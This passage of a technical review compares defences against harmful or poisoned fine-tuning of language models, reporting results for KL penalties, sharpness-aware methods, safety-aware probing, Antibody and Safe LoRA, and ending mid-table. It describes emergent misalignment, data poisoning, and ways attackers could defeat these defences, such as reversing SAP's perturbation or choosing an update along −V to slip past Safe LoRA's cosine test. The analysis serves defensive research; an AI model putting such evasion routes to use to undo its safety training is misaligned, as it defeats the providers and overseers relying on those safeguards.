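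For the 7B model, the mean percentages over the four files were:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
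| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the broad misalignment. On the 32B model, it reduced mean misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8%, compared with 4.5% for Interleaving++ and 0.6% for persona vectors.

LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, even on what the model learned about the training subject. The penalty was probably too weak to influence training, so this result is poor evidence against penalizing features in general.

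Kaczér and colleagues treat a high figure in the last column as good because it shows that the model learned the customer's narrow task. A provider may not mind if the model fails to learn bad medical advice, but the figure also shows how indiscriminately a KL penalty suppresses learning. On the legal file, λ = 0.01 left broad misalignment almost unchanged at 23.5%, while λ = 0.3 removed nearly all of it, along with nearly all the learning on the training subject.

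#### The cost to legitimate learning

Harmless tasks give a better measure of the cost. One was arithmetic in which "+" means multiply and "×" means add. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For the third, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Defence | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics by reinforcement learning |
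|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0 | 0 | 66.3 |
| None | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 29.4 | 39.5 | – |
| Persona vectors | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving++ | 36.1 | 40.3 | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped arithmetic. This effect is stronger than the two-token calculation suggests, where the customer's token would still reach a probability of about 0.91 at λ = 0.1. One possible explanation is that the code sums the penalty over all the tokens in an answer but averages the loss, which would multiply the effective λ. A provider should therefore tune λ for its own training code. The penalty did no harm on Faroese, but Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much it would hinder learning on real customer tasks.

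They recommend Interleaving++, which prevented most of the misalignment without stopping the model from learning any of the supervised tasks. Persona vectors worked very well in supervised training but severely disrupted reinforcement learning.

Small differences between these defences may not mean much. The fall from 18.8% to 1.6% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 1.6% and 1.0% isn't. Most of the scores come from single runs, and Domingues and colleagues warn that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The training data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length explained most of the apparent recovery of misaligned models after they saw a few good examples.

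#### Blocking selected features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalize changes only in features they have linked to misalignment. They train a deliberately misaligned copy of the model, then find which features changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many separate features. They keep the features that cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned copy.

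For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, z_w − z_w0)², where z_w is the feature's strength during fine-tuning and z_w0 is its strength before. The penalty therefore applies only when training raises the feature above its original strength. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, penalizing features found using bad financial advice reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six training subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training subject fell by 4.1%.

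That test used a λ of 13,000, while the LDIFS tests used at most 1. The penalties have different units, but the gap is a reason to try LDIFS at much higher strengths.

### Inputs that the penalty doesn't cover

A KL penalty computed on the customer's file measures changes only on that file, so it could stay at zero while the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

A penalty computed on one set of inputs can also protect the model's behavior on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Mukhoti and colleagues computed LDIFS only on satellite images, yet the features also stayed close to the originals on photographs of objects and traffic signs. The KL penalty in the emergent misalignment tests used only the customer's examples, but it also prevented misaligned answers to general questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *What Shapes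 Emergent Misalignment?* They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts in directions with moderate to high overlap.

That protection may not hold for a file with many harmful examples. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, a model trained with Learning without Forgetting, which uses only the customer's prompts, became much less safe as the harmful share of the mathematics file rose. A model trained with Dark Experience Replay, which uses stored safety prompts, kept most of its safety. This result fits the objection, but it isn't a clean test because the methods also differ in other ways.

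A provider can deal with part of the problem by computing the KL penalty on its own harmful prompts, using the aligned model's refusals as the reference. SafeGrad, a gradient-projection method covered later, uses KL divergence this way. The provider then has to run extra prompts in every fine-tuning job, and the model may still stop refusing harmful requests that are unlike those prompts.

### Training after the penalty stops

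Soligo and colleagues (2026, cited in Kaczér et al.) found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after brief training without the penalty. They also argue that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. If so, a model that has learned only the narrow behaviour under a penalty may need little further training to become broadly misaligned.

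This is a serious weakness if the customer can download the weights, since even an honest customer might train the model a little more. On a hosted service, the provider can apply the penalty to every update in every job, always with w0 as the reference. Under those conditions, the finding by Soligo and colleagues means that the provider can't save computation by dropping the penalty partway through a job, but it doesn't show that the defence fails.

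Misalignment can also return while a penalty is still in force, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw during prolonged fine-tuning with BLOCK-EM. Their evidence suggests that the model had come to rely on other features or layers. A KL penalty on outputs is harder to get around, because any internal change that alters the answers to the penalized prompts also raises the penalty. But Kaczér and colleagues trained for only one pass over each misaligned file, so their results don't show whether the KL penalty would keep working over a much longer job.

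## Sharpness-aware objectives during customer training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes where training computes the gradient, so that training tends to end at weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. Unlike the penalties described so far, it does not pull the model back toward the aligned one. Whether it protects refusals depends on which loss the provider applies it to.

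### The two steps of SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM to help image classifiers do better on images they had not seen. For a loss L, it looks for weights w that solve

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε)

Here ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood around w, not the strength of a proximal term. The sharpness at w is the highest loss within that radius minus the loss at w. SAM minimizes this highest loss, which equals the loss at w plus the sharpness.

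Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at w and move uphill by ρ, to w + ε, where ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w + ε and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate.

Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

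In the proximal example, the customer's loss is ½(w − 4)² and the aligned weight is 0. The gradient at 0 is −4, so the loss rises to the left. With ρ = 0.5, SAM steps uphill to −0.5, where the gradient is −4.5. It then applies that gradient to the original weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, this moves the weight from 0 to 0.45, while ordinary gradient descent would move it to 0.4.

In this example SAM leaves the aligned weight faster than ordinary training does, whereas a proximal term would slow the departure. Both SAM and ordinary training end at w = 4, where the SAM objective is also lowest. SAM changes where training ends only when there is a choice between sharp and flat regions. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the SAM objective is 0.5 at the first and 0.105 at the second, so minimizing it favors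 the flatter minimum despite its higher loss.

#### Adaptive SAM

Sharpness measured within a fixed radius depends on how the network scales its weights, which is also the problem with measuring the distance between weights. Suppose the output depends only on the product of two weights. The settings (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) then give identical models. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the product to 1.1 in the first case and to 1.3 in the second, so the second looks sharper.

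Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) replaces the condition ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. The uphill step becomes

ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖

In the example, a 10% increase in the second weight gives a product of 1.1 in both cases. In tests on image classifiers, adaptive sharpness also had a higher rank correlation with the gap between training and test performance, at 0.636 compared with 0.174 for ordinary sharpness.

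### Which loss becomes flatter

A provider could flatten any of three losses:

| Loss | Examples | What a flat region would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's loss | The uploaded file | Task performance, when the weights change a little |
| Safety loss | Harmful prompts with refusals | Refusals, when the weights change a little |
| Harmful loss | Harmful prompts with compliant answers | The low probability of harmful answers, when training tries to raise it |

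Applying SAM to the customer's loss flattens that loss but doesn't necessarily flatten either of the other two. In the two-weight example, the safety loss is 50x² + 0.5y² and the limit is 0.5. If the customer's loss is ½(x − 1)², it curves gently everywhere, so SAM doesn't steer training away from its minimum at x = 1. The safety loss there is 50, a hundred times the limit.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that fine-tuning leaves the shape of a model's loss on harmful content largely unchanged, regardless of the fine-tuning method. If that also holds for SAM, flattening the model's loss on customer data would do little to flatten its loss on harmful content.

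If the customer's data is poisoned, flattening the loss L could make the harmful behaviour harder to remove. The harmful examples are part of L, so SAM favours weights at which the harmful answers stay likely after any small change. Suppose a repair moves one weight by 0.2. This raises the loss on the harmful examples by 2 if the curvature of that loss is 100, but by only 0.02 if SAM has found a place where the curvature is 1.

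This is only an argument, since there doesn't seem to be a direct test of SAM on poisoned customer data for a language model. The nearest evidence comes from research on backdoors, and it is mixed. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) supports the worry, as its title indicates. But *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) uses SAM as part of a defence, and *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) uses it to make poisoned examples easier to find by widening the gap between them and clean ones.

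Foret and colleagues also found that training with SAM was about as robust to wrong labels as methods designed for that problem. That result may not apply to harmful answers in customer files. A harmful answer in a file of film reviews doesn't contradict the other examples the way a wrong label contradicts the correctly labelled examples around it.

### Guo and colleagues: flattening the customer's loss

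Guo and colleagues tested ASAM on harmless customer data. Their reason for trying it came from measurements of the Fisher matrix.

#### The Fisher measurements

They estimated the matrix separately for each weight matrix in each layer, once from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and once from 100 science questions with correct answers. They took the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the worst direction, as the sharpness of that part of the model. They found three things:

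- Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science. Across the model before extra safety training, the sharpest directions held 49.1% of the curvature in the top 64 for refusals and 27.1% for science. In one of the last layers the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%.
- Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers.
- Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it again, but only near the output. In the last layer's feed-forward block it rose 11.2 times, compared with about 1.2 times for science. The middle layers kept getting flatter.

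Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow "routing" pathway. The model still detects harmful requests, but its late layers no longer turn that signal into a refusal.

These measurements are hard to interpret because the estimate uses the gradient of a fixed refusal, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. If a refusal token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9, its gradient at the output grows tenfold. The Fisher matrix averages the square of the gradient, which grows a hundredfold. So a model that has stopped refusing tends to look sharper, whatever made it stop. The rise in sharpness may be partly a result of the collapse instead of its cause. It can't be entirely a result, because the middle layers became flatter at the same time.

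A second experiment copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first token of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the margin between refusing and complying. But the last layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the damage was.

Even if the measurements are accurate, they are evidence against relying on flatness alone. The model with extra safety training had a very flat loss on refusals, yet fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples still broke its safety training.

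#### Ordinary training, LoRA and adaptive SAM

Guo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, then measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each pair below gives the rate in percent after fine-tuning on 100 and 5,000 instructions, averaged over two runs.

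| Starting model | Before | Ordinary training | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 / 71.2 | 2.4 / 44.8 | 63.3 / 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 / 74.8 | 24.5 / 58.8 | 77.6 / 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 / 67.6 | 11.0 / 31.2 | 42.1 / 49.4 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 / 57.9 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 32.7 / 60.3 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 / 69.4 | 0.1 / 21.2 | 18.7 / 52.1 |
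| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 / 57.6 | 2.5 / 16.7 | 24.5 / 34.2 |

ASAM helped Qwen much more than Llama. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts by 31 to 54 percentage points on Qwen, but by only 8 to 18 on Llama. After 5,000 examples, most of the benefit was gone, and the released version of Qwen did slightly worse with ASAM than without it. Even at 100 examples, a model that gives unsafe answers to a third of harmful prompts isn't well protected.

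LoRA did far better than ASAM in every row, although it has no sharpness term. Guo and colleagues suggest that both methods suppress sharpness near the output, but they did not measure the Fisher matrix after training with either one, so this explanation is untested.

The training settings also differed between methods. All runs lasted five epochs, but the batch size was 20 for ordinary training, 10 for ASAM and 32 for LoRA, so 100 examples gave 25, 50 and about 20 updates respectively. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary training and ASAM and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. ASAM therefore took twice as many updates as ordinary training at the same learning rate, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

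Ordinary training seriously damaged the model's general knowledge as well as its refusals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%, the released version of Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. With LoRA, it scored 68.2% and 65.3% after the same numbers of examples. A customer would reject a model that had lost most of its general knowledge, so ordinary training is a poor baseline. Guo and colleagues don't report how well each model learned to follow the Alpaca instructions, so the models may also differ in how much they learned. A fair comparison would use models that had learned the task equally well.

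#### Choosing examples and repairing the model

Removing examples whose gradients conflict with safety reduces the damage at best. Guo and colleagues trained the released Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of choosing examples gave 66.7%, but on the model with the most safety training it gave a higher rate than random selection, 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

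Repair was much easier. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after a 100-example job, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example job. General test scores mostly held steady, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The paper doesn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, which is the obvious risk of such a repair. Still, if a provider can undo the damage from a benign job with 50 examples, doubling the training compute to use ASAM is hard to justify on these results.

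### Safety-aware probing

*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces safety-aware probing (SAP). Like SAM, SAP measures the gradient at a perturbed point, but it uses safety data to choose the perturbation. It perturbs the model's hidden states, the outputs that each layer passes to the next.

When Llama-2 was trained on Alpaca as the customer data, its loss on harmful answers fell along with its loss on that data. In many layers, the direction that lowered the customer's loss had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that made the model more harmful. Springer and colleagues show that a random update would almost certainly miss a small set of safety directions, so an overlap this large is well beyond chance.

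#### The algorithm

The provider needs pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. Let L_safe be the loss on the safe answers minus the loss on the harmful ones, so that a lower value means a safer model. Let V be a set of numbers added to the hidden states of layers 11 to 20. Each update then works as follows:

1. Find a harmful weight direction, ΔW = ε∇_W L_safe(W). Moving the weights this way makes safe answers less likely and harmful ones more likely.
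2. Set V to zero.
3. On the customer's data, consider the gap G(W, V) = L(W + ΔW, V) − L(W, V). If G is positive, the harmful move would raise the customer's loss. Compute the gradient of G with respect to V, which takes one gradient at W + ΔW and another at W.
4. Set V = β∇_V G. This small change to the hidden states makes the harmful move less attractive to the customer's loss.
5. With V in place, compute the gradient of the customer's loss with respect to the weights.
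6. Apply that gradient to the original weights: W ← W − α∇_W L(W, V). Then discard V and start again.

The finished model contains no trace of V, so it runs like any other fine-tuned model.

An example with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the customer's loss is ½(w + v − 4)², where v is the change to the hidden state, and larger values of w are more harmful. Training starts at w = 0 with ΔW = 0.1, β = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the gap with respect to v is 0.1, so v becomes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The gradient on w is then −3.5, and w moves to 0.35, compared with 0.4 under ordinary training and 0.45 under SAM.

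If the customer's ideal weight were −4, training would move w in the safe direction, and the same v would make each step larger at first, changing the first one from −0.4 to −0.45. SAP therefore slows harmful movement and speeds up safe movement, but it doesn't limit how far w can move in the harmful direction. In the harmful case, w would still eventually reach 3.5 if v stayed at 0.5.

The same thing happens with many weights. Let M hold the mixed second derivatives of the customer's loss with respect to W and V. To first order, V = βMᵀΔW, and SAP adds this term to the ordinary update:

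−αβMMᵀΔW

The added term's dot product with ΔW is −αβ‖MᵀΔW‖², which is never positive, so the term never pushes the weights in the harmful direction. A similar result, proved in the paper, is that raising G lowers L_safe after the next update. Both results hold for one small step, so they don't guarantee the same effect over a whole fine-tuning job.

#### Cost per update

Going by the algorithm, each update needs five gradients: one each for the safe and harmful answers, two for V, and one for the weights. Ordinary training needs one and SAM needs two. The measured slowdown was less than fivefold. An update on Llama-2-7B took 1.09 seconds instead of 0.38, and updates across three models took about 2.5 times as long on average as in ordinary training. Memory use hardly changed.

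Wu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal training time, and five epochs of SAP gave lower harmful scores and better task performance than 15 epochs of the alternatives.

#### Results with clean and poisoned data

The main tests used 2,000 Alpaca examples, 50 pairs of safe and harmful answers, and LoRA at rank 8. Wu and colleagues measured the harmful score on 1,000 prompts. For task performance they used BLEURT, which rates how close an answer is to a reference answer. The averages over Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were:

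| Method | Harmful score | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before customer training | 32.5 | 0.456 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4 | 0.516 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 26.2 | 0.511 |
| Lisa | 25.9 | 0.501 |
| SAP | 23.1 | 0.519 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on customer data raised the harmful score by only 4.9 points, while SAP finished 14.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning and so 9.4 points below the starting model. SAP was therefore adding new safety training through the paired answers, not just preserving the original training. This is useful to a provider, but it makes the result weaker evidence about preservation.

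SAP also lowered the harmful score when training adjusted all the weights. On Qwen3-0.6B, the score was 25.5 with SAP and 39.8 without it. On Llama-2-13B, with LoRA, the score was 22.1 with SAP and 34.4 without it.

For the poisoning tests, Wu and colleagues added harmful examples to the Alpaca file and trained Llama-2. The harmful scores were:

| Harmful ratio p | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Safety examples mixed in | SAP | SAP with Lisa |
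|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37.4 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 21.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.8 | 37.2 | 31.9 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.25 | 47.4 | 39.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 25.5 |

SAP scored 22.6 with clean data, so poisoned data still did some damage, but the score stayed below the model's 30.9 before customer training. SAP reduced task performance only slightly, with a BLEURT of 0.501 instead of 0.516 at p = 0.05 and almost no difference at the other ratios. It beat simply mixing in safety examples by two to four points, a modest lead for a method that takes more than twice as long per update. Combining SAP with Lisa gave a clearer gain.

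#### How much the details matter

The results didn't depend heavily on the exact settings. Across nine combinations of α and β, the harmful score on Llama-2 ranged from 20.4 to 25.5. Three samples of 50 answer pairs gave almost the same average, and merging them into one set of 150 lowered it by about 1.5 points. Scaling β in each layer by the overlap between the customer's gradient and the harmful gradient lowered the average from 23.1 to 21.8.

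Wu and colleagues varied which layers V affects and how large it is, but they did not try a random V of the same size, which would be a useful control. They suggest that SAP's small gains on the task come from a SAM-like benefit of perturbing the model at each step. A random V would show how much of the safety improvement also comes from this benefit, and how much depends on knowing the harmful direction.

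#### Attacks after release

Wu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who downloads a finished model. In one test, they trained the models on harmful AdvBench examples for 100 epochs. Models that had been through SAP became harmful more slowly at first, but by the end their harmfulness scores were only about 5 points lower than the others'. Only the models trained on instruction-following tasks clearly kept that advantage.

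In a second test, the attacker knew about SAP and reversed the sign of V to steer training in the harmful direction. The SAP model reached a harmful score of 27.6 after ten epochs, while an ordinary fine-tuned model reached about 60 by the fifth. But an attacker has no reason to use this method, because plain training on harmful examples works better. The first test is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that SAP delays an attacker who has the weights but does not stop one.

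### *Antibody*: flattening the harmful loss first

In *Antibody*, the provider flattens the model's loss on harmful examples before any customer fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the provider gives less weight to customer examples that look harmful.

#### Before customer training

SAM looks for the highest loss nearby. For harmful answers the danger lies in the other direction, because harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss on them. *Antibody* therefore defines sharpness as the largest fall within a radius ρ:

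L_sharp(w) = L_harm(w) − min_{‖φ − w‖ ≤ ρ} L_harm(φ)

The method estimates the minimum harmful loss within radius ρ by taking a single downhill step of length ρ. For a small radius, L_sharp is about ρ times the size of the harmful gradient, so lowering L_sharp reduces how much a harmful example can change the model's weights. Ordinary safety training keeps the harmful loss itself high.

These two aims seem to conflict, since an unlikely token has a large gradient at the output. By the chain rule, the gradient on the weights can then be small only if small changes in the weights barely affect the model's scores for the harmful answer. This is consistent with measurements at the start of customer training, where harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones in the flattened model, but large gradients after ordinary safety training.

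The provider minimizes the safety loss plus λL_sharp and recalculates λ at every update:

λ = max{0, (a − s·g)/‖s‖²}

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, s is the gradient of L_sharp, and a is the progress on sharpness that the provider requires. If the safety gradient already makes that much progress, λ is zero. With a constant λ, the update is the same as in Booster. Booster and Vaccine are earlier methods used before customer training.

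A third term prepares the model for the second stage. The provider moves the weights one step in the harmful direction and trains the model to keep giving generic refusals after that step.

#### During customer training

For each example with prompt x and answer y, *Antibody* compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal y_r:

r = ln(π_w(y | x) / π_w(y_r | x))

It then gives each example in the batch a weight proportional to e^r, scaled so that the weights add up to one. Suppose a batch has three benign examples with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −3. The harmful example gets about 0.2% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The provider doesn't need to label any examples, because the model's tendency to refuse identifies the suspect ones.

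This design has predictable weaknesses. The example weights are relative, so in a batch of purely harmful examples they still add up to one and the model still learns from them. The method also recalculates r with the current model weights, so a model that starts to become unsafe also becomes worse at identifying harmful examples. The third term in the first stage is meant to prevent this. If an honest customer, such as a security company, has data that the aligned model tends to refuse, the model will learn less from those examples.

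#### Results

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Each cell lists the harmful score and then the task score. For AlpacaEval, the task score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | SST2 sentiment | AG News topics | GSM8K mathematics | AlpacaEval instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at both stages | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 |
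| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 |
| *Antibody* | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

On the first three tasks, *Antibody* almost eliminated the harm and improved the task scores. It did much worse on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was twice Lisa's. AlpacaEval is the task most like a general chatbot's work, and its long, open-ended answers resemble harmful compliance more than one-word labels do. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run of 100 epochs on only 700 examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

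On GSM8K, *Antibody*'s harmful score stayed between about 1.0 and 1.3 as the share of harmful examples rose from 0 to 0.25, while the score after ordinary training rose from 2.1 to 27.9. *Antibody*'s score fell below 1 on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The experiments stopped at a share of 0.25, so they don't cover files in which most examples are harmful.

An ablation on GSM8K shows what each part contributes:

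| Parts in use | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flattening | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattening and weighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Flattening, weighting and refusals after a harmful step | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Flattening alone removed a little under half of the harm, so most of the full method's protection depends on the provider controlling the customer's fine-tuning job or preparing the model for that control.

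Flattening alone also seems to protect less as the fine-tuning job gets longer. In *Antibody*'s experiments with Booster, which uses the same kind of term, 20% of the data was harmful. Booster's harmful score rose from 1.6 after training on 500 examples to 9.1 after 1,000 and 44.5 after 2,500. A likely reason is that a long job moves the weights out of the flat region.

Combining two older methods, Booster before the customer's job and Lisa during it, gives results close to *Antibody*'s. On Llama-2-7B, the combination's mean harmful score across the first three tasks was 1.8, compared with 1.3 for *Antibody*. On Gemma-2-9B the combination did better, at 2.7 compared with 4.7, mainly because *Antibody* scored 11.3 on sentiment. *Antibody* had better task accuracy on both models.

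The learning rate is a more serious limit. *Antibody*'s main experiments used 10⁻⁵, and its harmful score began to rise significantly at 10⁻⁴. Wu and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ as their default, and Guo and colleagues used twice that for LoRA, so the value isn't extreme. A provider using *Antibody* would therefore have to cap the rate.

The one-time safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, because for every example the provider has to compute the probability of a refusal as well as the probability of the customer's answer.

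## Projections built from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights

Distance penalties discourage all changes to the weights, including harmless ones. A provider could instead restrict the direction of the update, but it would then need to know which directions are safe. It could look for them in V, the difference between the weights of its own aligned and unaligned models, which is the change made by alignment training.

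### Orthogonal projection

An orthogonal projection keeps the part of an update that lies in a chosen set of directions and removes the part at right angles to them. In the earlier two-weight example, where x was the sensitive weight, projecting the update (0.2, 0.5) onto the y axis gives (0, 0.5), which removes the change to x.

The provider projects an update onto a direction u of length 1 by multiplying the update by the matrix uuᵀ. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the update (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. Projecting the result again leaves it unchanged. The cosine similarity between the original and projected updates, which measures how closely they point the same way, is also 0.6. For any orthogonal projection, this cosine equals the fraction of the update's length that remains.

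With weight matrices, the provider projects each column of the update. A layer turns an input h into Wh, so the update changes the layer's output by ΔWh, which is a combination of the columns of ΔW. To keep these changes within the directions that the columns of V span, the provider multiplies ΔW by

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

### How Safe LoRA corrects an update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply this idea after the customer's training has finished. For each weight matrix with a LoRA update, the provider takes these steps:

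1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get V.
2. Build a matrix C from V, using either the formula for P or a faster substitute.
3. Multiply the finished update by C to get CΔW.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

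The threshold limits the loss of performance on the customer's task, because the provider changes only the layers where C alters the update's direction most. Since ΔW is proportional to BA, the provider can apply C by replacing B with CB, and the adapter keeps its original size.

Safe LoRA needs no safety examples or access to the customer's file, and the provider can try several thresholds without retraining. The method does need an unaligned counterpart of the provider's model. Hsu and colleagues normally use the pretrained base model, such as Llama-2-7B for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They got very similar results with a chat model whose safety they had removed by training it on harmful data.

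### What the matrix does to the update

The exact formula has a problem when V is square and full rank, meaning that its columns span every possible direction. V then has an inverse, and

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

The projector is the identity matrix, so it changes nothing. Every cosine is 1, so no layer falls below a threshold smaller than 1. If V has more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse.

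In Llama-2-7B, the attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues trained are square. Yang and colleagues report that V has an effective rank of about 700 out of 4,000 for this model, so its size is concentrated in relatively few directions. But the exact formula treats all directions in which V is nonzero the same, so the projection removes nothing unless V is exactly zero in some directions.

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless got good results with the exact formula. After training on 100 harmful examples, a model corrected this way had a harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5, compared with 4.66 without correction. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66. Perhaps V was rank-deficient, or rounding errors made the computed inverse inaccurate. They don't report the rank of V, which would help settle this.

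Their default is the faster form

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They report that it takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17. The saving hardly matters to a provider. Even if 2.17 seconds covers only one matrix, all 64 in their Llama-2 experiments would take under two and a half minutes, once for each aligned model.

The faster form isn't a projection. Suppose V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.1. Then ‖V‖ is about 0.316, and C multiplies an update by about 0.28 in one direction and 0.03 in the other, where a projection would multiply by 1 or 0. C therefore shrinks the update even in the direction that alignment training changed most, and applying it twice would shrink the update further. Doubling V also doubles C, while a projection would stay the same.

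For a square V, the average of these multipliers equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If a typical entry were 0.001, the average multiplier would also be 0.001. Even if V were nonzero in only 700 of its 4,096 directions, their average multiplier would be only about 0.006. In either case, "projecting" a layer's update would nearly delete it.

The cosine test is also unreliable because, with C in place of a true projection, the cosine no longer equals the share of the update that remains. In the example, C multiplies an update confined to the second direction by 0.03 but doesn't change where it points. The cosine between the original update and the result is therefore 1, so Safe LoRA keeps the whole update, even though alignment training changed that direction least.

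A projection also treats V and −V the same way, so the exact projector keeps all of the update −V, which would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one. With the faster form, the cosine between −V and its projection is 0.96 in the example, well above the thresholds that researchers have used for Safe LoRA. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't seem to reverse V in this way, but an attacker who could choose the update might.

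### Tests on harmful and mixed data

In their first tests, Hsu and colleagues trained on only 100 harmful examples and then corrected every LoRA matrix. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal keyword. MT-Bench measures general answer quality from 1 to 10. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training file.

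| Model and treatment | Harmfulness | Attack success rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, before customer training | 1.058 | 3.03 | 6.31 |
| Llama-2, ordinary LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76 | 4.54 |
| Llama-2, SafeInstr | 1.064 | 1.21 | 5.74 |
| Llama-2, Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3, before customer training | 1.097 | 7.27 | 5.18 |
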